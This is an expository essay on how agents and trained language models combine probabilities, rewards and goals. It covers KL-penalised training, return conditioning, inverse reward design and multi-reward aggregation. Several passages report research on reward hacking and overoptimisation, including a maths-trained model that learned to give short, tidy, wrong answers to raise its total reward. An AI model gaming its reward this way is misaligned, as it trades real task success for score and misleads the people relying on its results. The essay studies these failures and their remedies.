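This reading explains what the penalty is for. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the reply with the highest reward, so the model loses the variety it learned from human text. The reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. For example, instead of using reinforcement learning, a developer could draw many replies from the original model and keep each with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward).

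Conditioning on success makes an agent optimistic when outcomes depend on luck, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty need not. Suppose the reward for a reply depends on how a user happens to react. The penalty applies only to the model's choice of words, so the optimal policy weights each reply by an exponential of its expected reward, averaged over the user's possible reactions.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the formula in reverse. The difference in reward between two replies equals the change in their log odds, divided by β. In the table, the odds of A against C fall from 14 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1 when β is 1. The logarithm of the ratio between these odds is 2, so C's reward is 2 higher than A's. Developers can therefore fit a language model to people's comparisons of replies without first training a separate reward model.

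The Bayesian reading does not show that the reward is good evidence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for people's real preferences and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As training moved a language model further from its starting point, the large reward model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty did not improve the large reward model's score at a given distance from the starting point.

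Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the reward sometimes contains enormous errors. Suppose the original model gives a worthless reply one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000. Raising that reply's probability to 1 in 100 adds about 10 to the average reward but only about 0.08 to the divergence, so with β at 1 the training objective rises by almost 10. The formula counts a mistaken score the same as an accurate one, so a developer who doubts the score has to adjust it first, as GiveWell does with its estimates.

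### Asking for a high return

Another way to build an agent is to train a model on records of past behaviour and then condition its predictions on success. The Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns to predict an agent's next action from what has happened so far and from the return, the total reward the agent went on to receive. To use the model, someone specifies a high return and carries out the action the model predicts.

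Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) explain in *You Can't Count on Luck* why this goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Take the earlier gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and the safe option that pays 0.5. If the records contain 1,000 examples of each, about ten gambles returned 5 and no safe choice did. A model asked for a return of 5 will always gamble, because every return of 5 in the records came from a gamble. But those gambles were lucky, and the model will receive only 0.05 on average.

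A user who knew the best achievable average could avoid the mistake here by asking for 0.5, which would produce the safe choice. In a longer task, though, the user rarely knows that average, and a lucky sequence of bad actions can have the same return as an ordinary sequence of good ones.

Paster and colleagues' solution, ESPER, groups the records so that chance events in the environment don't affect which group a record belongs to. It then labels each record with its group's average return. All the gambles get the label 0.05 and all the safe choices get 0.5, so asking for the highest available label produces the safe choice. In tests that included the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against a partly random opponent, ESPER achieved returns closer to those requested than ordinary conditioning did.

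*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) takes a related approach, conditioning only on the features of a successful record that the agent could control. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) studies when ordinary conditioning finds a near-optimal policy. Its guarantees require an almost deterministic environment and records that include the desired return, which are stronger assumptions than dynamic programming needs. The successful repairs replace the return an action happened to get with the return it gets on average, so they again base the choice on expected value.

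### Reward as evidence about what people want

In return-conditioned models and language-model training, the reward itself defines success. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. De Font-Reaulx's theory similarly treats an animal's reward signal as evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value.

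The method assumes that designers choose a reward function because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. In one of the paper's examples, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and imagines landscapes of grass and dirt paths. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that takes its reward function literally may walk across the lava.

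I chose the numbers in this version. Suppose the reward function gives lava a score of 0 and crossing it would save the robot 3 points. Before reading the reward function, the robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to lava really being worth −100 and 0.9 to it being harmless.

1. If the designer only imagined grass and paths, any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour. The 0 is therefore no evidence that lava is harmless, and the chance of disaster remains 0.1. Crossing has an expected value of 3 − 0.1 × 100 = −7, so the robot should go round.
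2. If the designer tested the robot on landscapes with lava, the 0 means much more. Suppose a designer who considered lava disastrous would have left its score at 0 only 2 per cent of the time, while one who considered it harmless would always have done so. The odds of disaster fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 450. Crossing now has an expected value of about 2.8, so the robot should cross.

The same reward function thus supports opposite actions, depending on where it came from. The robot still ranks its actions by expected value in both cases, but it averages over what the designer might want as well as over what might happen. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own robot plans more cautiously and gives extra weight to the worst plausible reward function.)

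*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the idea by treating comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and even switching a robot off as choices that people make for reasons. It uses one formula to learn from all of them. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system for a version of Minecraft. The assistant has to work out which building a person wants, from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, while helping to build it. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation or by model-free reinforcement learning, and in a study with people it reduced the number of actions they needed.

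These methods need a reasonable prior and a reasonable account of how people choose what to write or do. If the robot's prior gives no probability to lava being harmful, no evidence will make it careful. The methods also assume that people already have definite preferences for the robot to learn. A designer who has never thought about lava might have no view on how much damage the robot may risk to save time, and might form one only when the robot asks.

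### What language models choose by

Researchers have to infer a language model's rule for choosing between actions from its choices, as they do with people, because nobody writes one into the model. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave GPT-4o and many other models choices between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and fitted a utility to each outcome. They also offered lotteries over the outcomes. The larger the model, the closer the utility of a lottery was to the expected utility of its outcomes. On open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

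This suggests that probabilities affect the models' choices roughly as expected utility theory requires. But a model that always chose the lottery with the best chance of a good outcome would often make the same choices. The two rules lead to different choices only when the stakes are unequal, as they are for the deer.

A model can also contain information about expected value without using it to choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models to predict which gambles people would take. The models' predictions were closer to expected value than people's actual choices were.

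The closest evidence about counting reasons comes from factual questions. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* that when retrieved documents disagree, language models tend to favor the answer that appears more often. This is sensible if the documents are independent, but if three of them copy the same article, the model counts one piece of evidence three times. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the results may not hold for current agents.

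One experiment could show which of the three rules an agent follows. The agent must decide whether to delete some old files. There is a 0.95 probability that nobody needs them, in which case deleting them saves $1, and a 0.05 probability that somebody does, in which case deleting them costs $100. Keeping the files costs nothing, and for 10 cents the agent can ask their owner first. The expected value is −$4.05 for deleting and $0.85 for asking, so an agent that ranks by expected value should ask. An agent that goes by the most probable good outcome should delete the files. To test for counting, the experimenter could restate one reason for deletion in three ways. The probabilities and payoffs would stay the same, so an agent that changed its answer would be responding to the number of reasons.

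## Weighing several goals at once

The agent deciding about the old files could compare its options easily because the saving and the damage were both in dollars. Most goals have no shared unit. A delivery robot may have to be fast, gentle with its load and considerate to pedestrians. Even if it knows how well each route serves each goal, it still needs a rule for combining the goals.

### Adding and multiplying

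Suppose an agent has two goals, and the first counts twice as much as the second. It can score an action by adding the probabilities of meeting each goal, each multiplied by its weight, or by multiplying the probabilities together. In a product, the weight has to be an exponent, because doubling the first probability would double every action's score and leave the ranking unchanged.

| | Chance of meeting the first goal | Chance of meeting the second goal | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
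|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| Option B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.125 |

The sum favours A, while the product favours B. In the sum, A's 0.4 advantage on the first goal outweighs its 0.4 disadvantage on the second whenever the first goal counts for more. The product depends on ratios. A's chance on the first goal is 1.8 times B's, but B's chance on the second is five times A's, so the first goal would have to count at least 2.74 times as much as the second for the product to favour A.

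Either rule can give the correct expected value. If each goal is worth something by itself, the expected value is the weighted sum. If the agent gains nothing unless it meets both goals, as with a bridge that must hold at both ends, the expected value depends on the chance of meeting both. That chance is 0.09 for A and 0.25 for B if success on one goal doesn't affect the chance of success on the other.

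Ranking plans by the product of their chances of meeting each of two goals can favour a plan that never meets both. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide which goal to pursue, and always achieves the one it pursues. Its chance of meeting each goal is 0.5, so the product is 0.25. A balanced plan with a 0.4 chance of meeting each goal ranks lower, with a product of 0.16.

Multiplication also has trouble with zeros, since an option that scores zero on one goal scores zero overall. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which is about choosing lists of items to show to users, multiplies scores in this way and replaces very low ones with a small positive floor. It points out that a sum would let high scores on some objectives offset a low one. But it first rescales each objective so that the worst list in a group gets 0 and the best gets 1. If A and B were the only two lists, A would score 1 and 0, B would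 score 0 and 1, and with any floor below 1 the weighted product would favour A. Rescaling removes the information that A's 0.1 was nearly hopeless while B's 0.5 was tolerable. (Real groups contain more lists, which makes the effect less extreme.)

### When an easy goal pays for a hard one

Developers often train a language model on a fixed weighted sum of several rewards. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers to maths problems equally for being correct, following a format and staying short. Within five training steps, the model learned to give short, correctly formatted answers that were usually wrong, and the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

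Their remedy raises the weight of any reward that is lagging behind the others, fluctuating or no longer improving. These are the average scores of one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on three sets of maths problems:

| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

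Fixed weighting produced the highest equally weighted average, but it gave up too much accuracy for tidiness. With a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, adaptive weights improved accuracy from 15.9 to 18.6 with almost no loss in the other scores. So the weights are only part of the explanation. Under equal weights, a short, tidy, wrong answer earns 2 and one that is also correct earns 3, so a learner that could find the correct ones would prefer them. But once most of a model's attempts are wrong, it has few correct ones to learn from.

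Changing the weights on the goals may not help much. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a larger model to solve maths problems within a length limit. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers were too long, because keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On problems from a hard mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

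This remedy reintroduces multiplication, because the conditional length reward is the product of "correct" and "short". The total reward is correctness plus that product. A wrong but short answer used to earn as much as a correct but long one, but now it earns nothing.

### Reward and effort as probabilities

Another way to compare unlike goals is to turn each of them into a probability. Christopoulos and Schrater (2015), in *Dynamic Integration of Value Information into a Common Probability Currency*, give the example of a footballer who is running with the ball. A nearby teammate is easy to reach, a distant one is better placed to score, and both facts change while the player runs. In their model, an option's "relative desirability" is the probability that it gives the highest reward for the least effort. The calculation has four steps:

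1. For each goal i, a separate controller works out the best plan from the current position and its expected cost Vᵢ, which includes effort and a penalty for missing the target.
2. The probability that goal i is the cheapest is approximately exp(−βVᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(−βVⱼ), where β is an inverse temperature and Σ sums over all the goals.
3. The probability that goal i is the most rewarding depends on the task. If only one target will pay and all would pay the same amount, it is the chance that target i is the one. If the amounts vary, it is the chance that target i has the highest average reward over N attempts.
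4. The desirability of goal i is the product of these two probabilities, divided by the sum of the products for all the goals.

Suppose the near pass has a 0.8 probability of taking less effort, and the distant pass has a 0.7 probability of being more rewarding. Multiplying each pass's two probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the near pass and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the distant one. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.38, gives desirabilities of 0.63 and 0.37.

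The agent doesn't then pick the winner. It blends the plans,

movement now = Σ desirabilityᵢ × (movement that plan i recommends now)

carries out a small part of the result and recalculates. If one goal is clearly better, the agent moves straight towards it. If two are about equally desirable, it moves between them until one gains an advantage.

Christopoulos and Schrater simulated several published experiments on reaching. When people have to start moving before they know which of two targets is correct, they head for a point between them and correct their course when the target is revealed. The simulated hand did the same. It also shifted its path when one target moved, and headed more towards a target that had recently been correct several times in a row or towards the side with more targets. In simulated eye movements, the eye often landed between two targets that were 30 degrees apart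 but went directly to one of them when they were 90 degrees apart, a pattern also found in three monkeys. The model could also copy a pentagon, making more mistakes on the middle sides than on the first or last.

The reaching results are weaker evidence of blended plans than they look. If the target will be revealed halfway through the reach, starting towards the middle reduces the correction the hand is likely to need, so an agent that minimised expected effort would often do the same. The eye movements are stronger evidence. The eye moves too fast to correct its course on the way, so a movement that lands between two targets reaches neither. An agent that ranked complete movements by expected value would not choose such a movement, but one that blends plans will make it whenever it runs out of time to choose between them.

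These experiments can't show whether the brain multiplies. A companion paper, *A Biologically Plausible Computational Theory for Value Integration and Action Selection* (Christopoulos, Bonaiuto and Andersen, 2015), describes a network of simulated neurons for the same kind of task. Signals for a target's location and expected reward excite the neurons that plan movements, signals for effort inhibit them, and the planning neurons add these signals together. Its simulated reaches also head for the middle first.

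### Where desirability and expected value part

As at the deer's pool, the option with the higher expected reward can have the lower chance of being the most rewarding. Suppose one target always pays 1 and another pays 10 with probability 0.2, so that its expected reward is 2. This is the chance that the risky target has the higher average:

| Number of attempts | Chance that the risky target pays more on average |
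|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.95 |

If the two targets take equal effort, an agent with a single attempt prefers the safe target by four to one, and an agent with 50 attempts nearly always prefers the risky one. For long series, Christopoulos and Schrater replace the exact probability with an S-shaped function of the difference in expected rewards. This function always favours the target with the higher expected reward. The conflict with expected value therefore arises when the series is short and the payoffs are skewed.

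Multiplying the two probabilities causes a different departure. With two targets and the S-shaped approximation, the odds in favour of the first are

exp(a × difference in expected reward − β × difference in effort)

so the product of probabilities turns out to be a weighted sum of reward and effort. The number a sets how much a unit of reward counts, and it falls as rewards become more variable. Suppose a distant target offers 4 more units of reward than a near one and costs 3 more units of effort. If reward and effort have the same unit, the distant target is better by 1. With a and β both at 1, its desirability is 0.73. If the rewards become twice as variable while their averages stay the same, a falls to 0.5 and the desirability falls to 0.27. The expected values haven't changed, but the agent now prefers the near target.

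Christopoulos and Schrater regard a changing exchange rate as an advantage, because opportunities and dangers change too. A changing rate may be a reasonable way to handle unreliable estimates of reward, but it has the same effect when the estimates are very accurate and the rewards simply vary a lot.

The model also has trouble when goals conflict sharply. If one option is certainly more rewarding and the other certainly easier, both products are zero, and dividing by their sum gives 0 ÷ 0. Christopoulos and Schrater reply that no brain calculates without noise, and that a little noise makes both options equally desirable. But indifference is a poor answer if the harder option would save the agent's life and the easier one would only spare it a short walk. A trade-off between goals depends on how much better each option is, which the probability of being best doesn't measure.

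### Counting the same evidence twice

Whatever quantity an agent ranks its actions by, several of its subsystems may respond to the same fact. If two of the deer's subsystems respond to one rustle, and each produces 10 decibans of evidence for a predator, adding them gives 20, and the deer greatly overestimates the danger.

An agent can correct for the overlap by discounting the measurements if it knows how correlated their errors are. Two equally noisy measurements whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.1 independent ones. But the agent has to learn each correlation from experience, and with many subsystems there are many to learn.

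Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried something similar with rewards. In their experiments the rewards for format, length and structure were zero whenever an answer was not accurate, so all the rewards tended to rise and fall together. This follows the conditional design of Liu and colleagues, which means that the remedy for easy goals creates overlap. Olaleye and colleagues transform the rewards into uncorrelated components, a step that statisticians call whitening, and apply the weights to those. For two rewards with intended weights of 1 and 0.5, the formula gives these weights on the rewards themselves, once they are on a common scale:

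| Correlation between the rewards | Weight on the first | Weight on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | −0.25 |

When the correlation between two rewards is above 0.8, the method trains the model to do worse on the second goal. In a maths task where the two rewards were almost identical, for example, the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In a task with three or four rewards, the method achieved a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, by nearly 4 per cent, but accuracy on new problems did not improve. The method also changed how the rewards were normalised, so the higher training reward may not come from whitening.

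Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that correlated rewards need no correction if the weights represent how much each reward matters. A meal that is both tasty and nourishing is better than one that is only tasty, even if tasty meals are usually nourishing. But two reports of the same rustle should count as only one rustle. An agent should therefore remove overlap from evidence about a single question but leave it in payoffs from separate goals. It can do this only if it knows which of its numbers are evidence and which are payoffs.

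### Bids that overstate their case

An agent that follows its most confident subsystem will favor overconfident ones. Suppose two subsystems estimate the probability that a plan will work. One outputs 0.7, which is about right, and the other always outputs 0.99. The agent will always follow the second, even though the first is more accurate.

One remedy is to make influence depend on past accuracy, and a betting market does this automatically. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study markets in which everyone follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes that maximises the long-run growth of wealth. Someone who considers an event more probable than its market price stakes the fraction

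(p − m) ÷ (1 − m)

of their wealth on it, where p is their own probability and m is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Staking everything on each favourable bet would maximise expected profit, but one loss would then be ruinous. Kelly bettors instead maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, so they are still maximising expected utility.

When supply equals demand, the price is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If the two subsystems start with half of the wealth each, the price is 0.845. The boastful one stakes 94 per cent of its wealth on success, and the other stakes 17 per cent on failure:

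| | Share of wealth before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Says 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.03 |

The subsystem that overstates its chances gains a little from each success and loses almost everything at the first failure, after which the price drops to 0.71. In general, the market multiplies each bettor's wealth by the probability the bettor gave to the actual outcome, divided by the market's probability for it. This is Bayes' rule, with wealth in place of the probability that a bettor is right.

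Beygelzimer and colleagues also apply a guarantee from learning theory. If we score each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome (lower is better), the market's total score can exceed any bettor's by at most ln(1 ÷ w), where w is that bettor's initial share of the wealth. With 100 equally rich bettors, this limit is about 4.6, however long the market runs and whatever the outcomes.

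Cautious bettors can stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, which is equivalent to moving their own probability towards the market's. Their influence on the price is then proportional to their wealth times that fraction. The fraction indicates how confident they are, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that bettors learn it from their own record. In a simulation where everyone staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price gave extra weight to recent events and remained more volatile, which would be a drawback in a stable world but might help in a changing one.

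The market has several limits as a design for an agent. Its bettors ignore their own effect on the price, which is unrealistic if there are only a few of them. A bettor who predicts well but bets badly can still lose its wealth. The market also needs outcomes to settle its bets, but a deer, for example, can't wait for a lion to attack to find out which of its subsystems was right about lions.

A less obvious limit is that the market averages its bettors' probabilities without combining the evidence behind them. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely at first, and two subsystems each have a separate clue that favours the same outcome by 4 to 1. Together the clues favour it by 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. But each subsystem alone assigns it a probability of 0.8, so the price is 0.8. Averaging keeps the agent from counting a shared clue twice, but it also makes the agent undercount separate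 clues. Bayesian updating in these markets adjusts how much each bettor is trusted, so the agent still has to combine the clues in some other way.

### Should accuracy buy priority?

If a subsystem has predicted well, the agent should trust its predictions more, but that doesn't make the subsystem's goal more important. For example, a deer's hunger subsystem should not gain influence over how much danger the deer accepts just because it is excellent at predicting where food is.

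*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a case in which the accuracy of people's predictions should affect how much priority their goals get. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy in advance.

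No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can match it. Critch and Russell prove that a policy which can't be improved for one party without making it worse for another must maximise

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

where w is the weight each party starts with, P is the probability that party gave to what the robot has seen, and E[U] is its expected utility by its own beliefs. The weights therefore change as they do among Kelly bettors. If the parties share the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and the weights stay fixed, as in an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

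The result suits people who disagree and intend to keep disagreeing. But Alice and Bob can't both be right about the colour, and whatever the true chance of a red cake, the betting policy gives them a total of 30, compared with 40 for equal shares. The subsystems of a single agent can usually pool what they know, which leaves them no disagreement to bet on. So a single agent should normally use accuracy to weight its predictions, not to change the importance of its goals.

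### One goal with huge payoffs

When an agent ranks actions by a measure that includes magnitudes, such as expected value, the goal with the largest numbers can dominate the choice. Sometimes it should, as when the deer counts an attack as a hundred times worse than a missed drink. But a goal's numbers may be large only because of the units used to measure it.

The same thing happens when developers train language models with a method that compares several answers to one question and rewards those above the group's average. If they add up the rewards before dividing by the spread of the totals, the reward with the widest spread has the most influence. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning written music into programs, warns that such rewards can override the developer's intended weights, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar warning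 about rewards with a larger scale.

GDPO's remedy is to normalise each reward separately before adding them. This also keeps information that the older method loses. Suppose the model gives two answers, and each can earn two yes-or-no rewards. If the first earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the older method scores them at −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both rewards, the older method gives the same scores, while GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41. Liu and colleagues report that, in a test where a small model had to call software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. *Two is better than one* (2026) changed only the order of adding and normalising, and adding first consistently lowered the scores on maths and general knowledge. *C-MORAL* (2026), a system for designing molecules, uses GDPO with every weight set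 to 1 by default.

Normalising can also remove differences that matter. For the deer after the rustle, drinking has an expected payoff of 0.95 for thirst and −5 for safety, while fleeing has 0 for both. If we rescale each goal to run from 0 to 1, drinking scores 1 for thirst and 0 for safety, fleeing scores the reverse, and with equal weights the deer is indifferent. It would still be indifferent if an attack were a thousand times worse. An agent that normalises its payoffs therefore has to choose weights that reflect how much is at stake for each goal.

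*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) keeps these two adjustments apart. It divides each reward by its standard deviation to put them all on a similar scale, then multiplies the reward for covering the right topics by 2 because that goal matters more. The factor of 2 was the value that worked best among those tried, so keeping the adjustments separate gives a developer a place to set a goal's importance but doesn't determine the number.

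### Wishes in the place of beliefs

An agent that writes its preferences as beliefs can measure everything on a single scale, but its preferences can then affect what it perceives. Suppose the deer sees a shimmer in the distance that is twice as likely to appear when water is there as when it isn't. Water is there on one day in five, so the shimmer raises the chance of water from 0.2 to 0.33. If the deer instead uses its preferred probability of 0.8 as its prior, it puts the chance at 0.89 and may walk a long way to a dry hollow.

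Later versions of active inference avoid this by keeping preferences apart from predictions, but the preferences then act as a utility function, which is rather awkward to use with several goals. The agent can make a goal count for more only by making its preferred outcome more probable. For instance, raising the preference for water from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the difference in payoff between water and no water from 1.39 to 4.60. One number then represents both how much the agent wants something and how sure it is about what it wants, so it can't represent a goal that matters a great deal but is still unclear.

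### Merging early or late

All four failures occur when a single number represents several quantities. An agent needs to represent how probable an outcome is, how much it matters and how far to trust the source of the information. It can store these separately and combine them when it chooses an action, or it can store only the combined strength of each bid.

The best argument for keeping the probability and the loss separate is that they change for different reasons. A bid of 5 for fleeing could come from a 0.05 chance of losing 100 or a 0.5 chance of losing 10. If the deer learns that the animal in the bush is a fox, which could inflict a loss of at most 2, the bid should fall to 0.1 in the first case and to 1 in the second. A deer that has stored only the 5 can't tell which new bid is right. It also can't work out whether to listen for longer, because further silence would change the probability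 but not the loss.

The best argument for merging the estimates into one number is speed. A footballer with a defender approaching has no time to recombine three quantities for every teammate, but can choose using a single number for each option. In a stable environment with plenty of feedback, trial and error can adjust the merged numbers until they produce good choices, even if the agent doesn't know what they consist of. Merged numbers also take less memory and leave fewer estimates to get wrong. They become dangerous when the agent faces a change it has not met in practice.

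An agent should therefore learn and store the quantities separately, merge them as late as time allows, and keep precomputed merged values only for familiar and urgent situations. Such an agent can also check whether a precomputed value is out of date by recalculating it when it has time.

None of the recent training methods has a separate number for how trustworthy a reward is. Adding up the rewards before normalising them mixes scale, importance and trustworthiness from the start. GDPO and the summarisation system separate scale from importance. Yuan and colleagues allow a fixed statement of importance alongside the weights that adapt during training, although by default they treat all rewards as equally important. The summarisation system gives less weight to a reward that varies a lot, on the assumption that the variation reflects scale. Yuan and colleagues give such a reward more weight,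 because they take the variation as a sign that the model hasn't finished learning. The variation could also mean that the scorer is unreliable, in which case the developer should trust the reward less. To find out, a developer could score the same answers several times and measure how much the scores differ.
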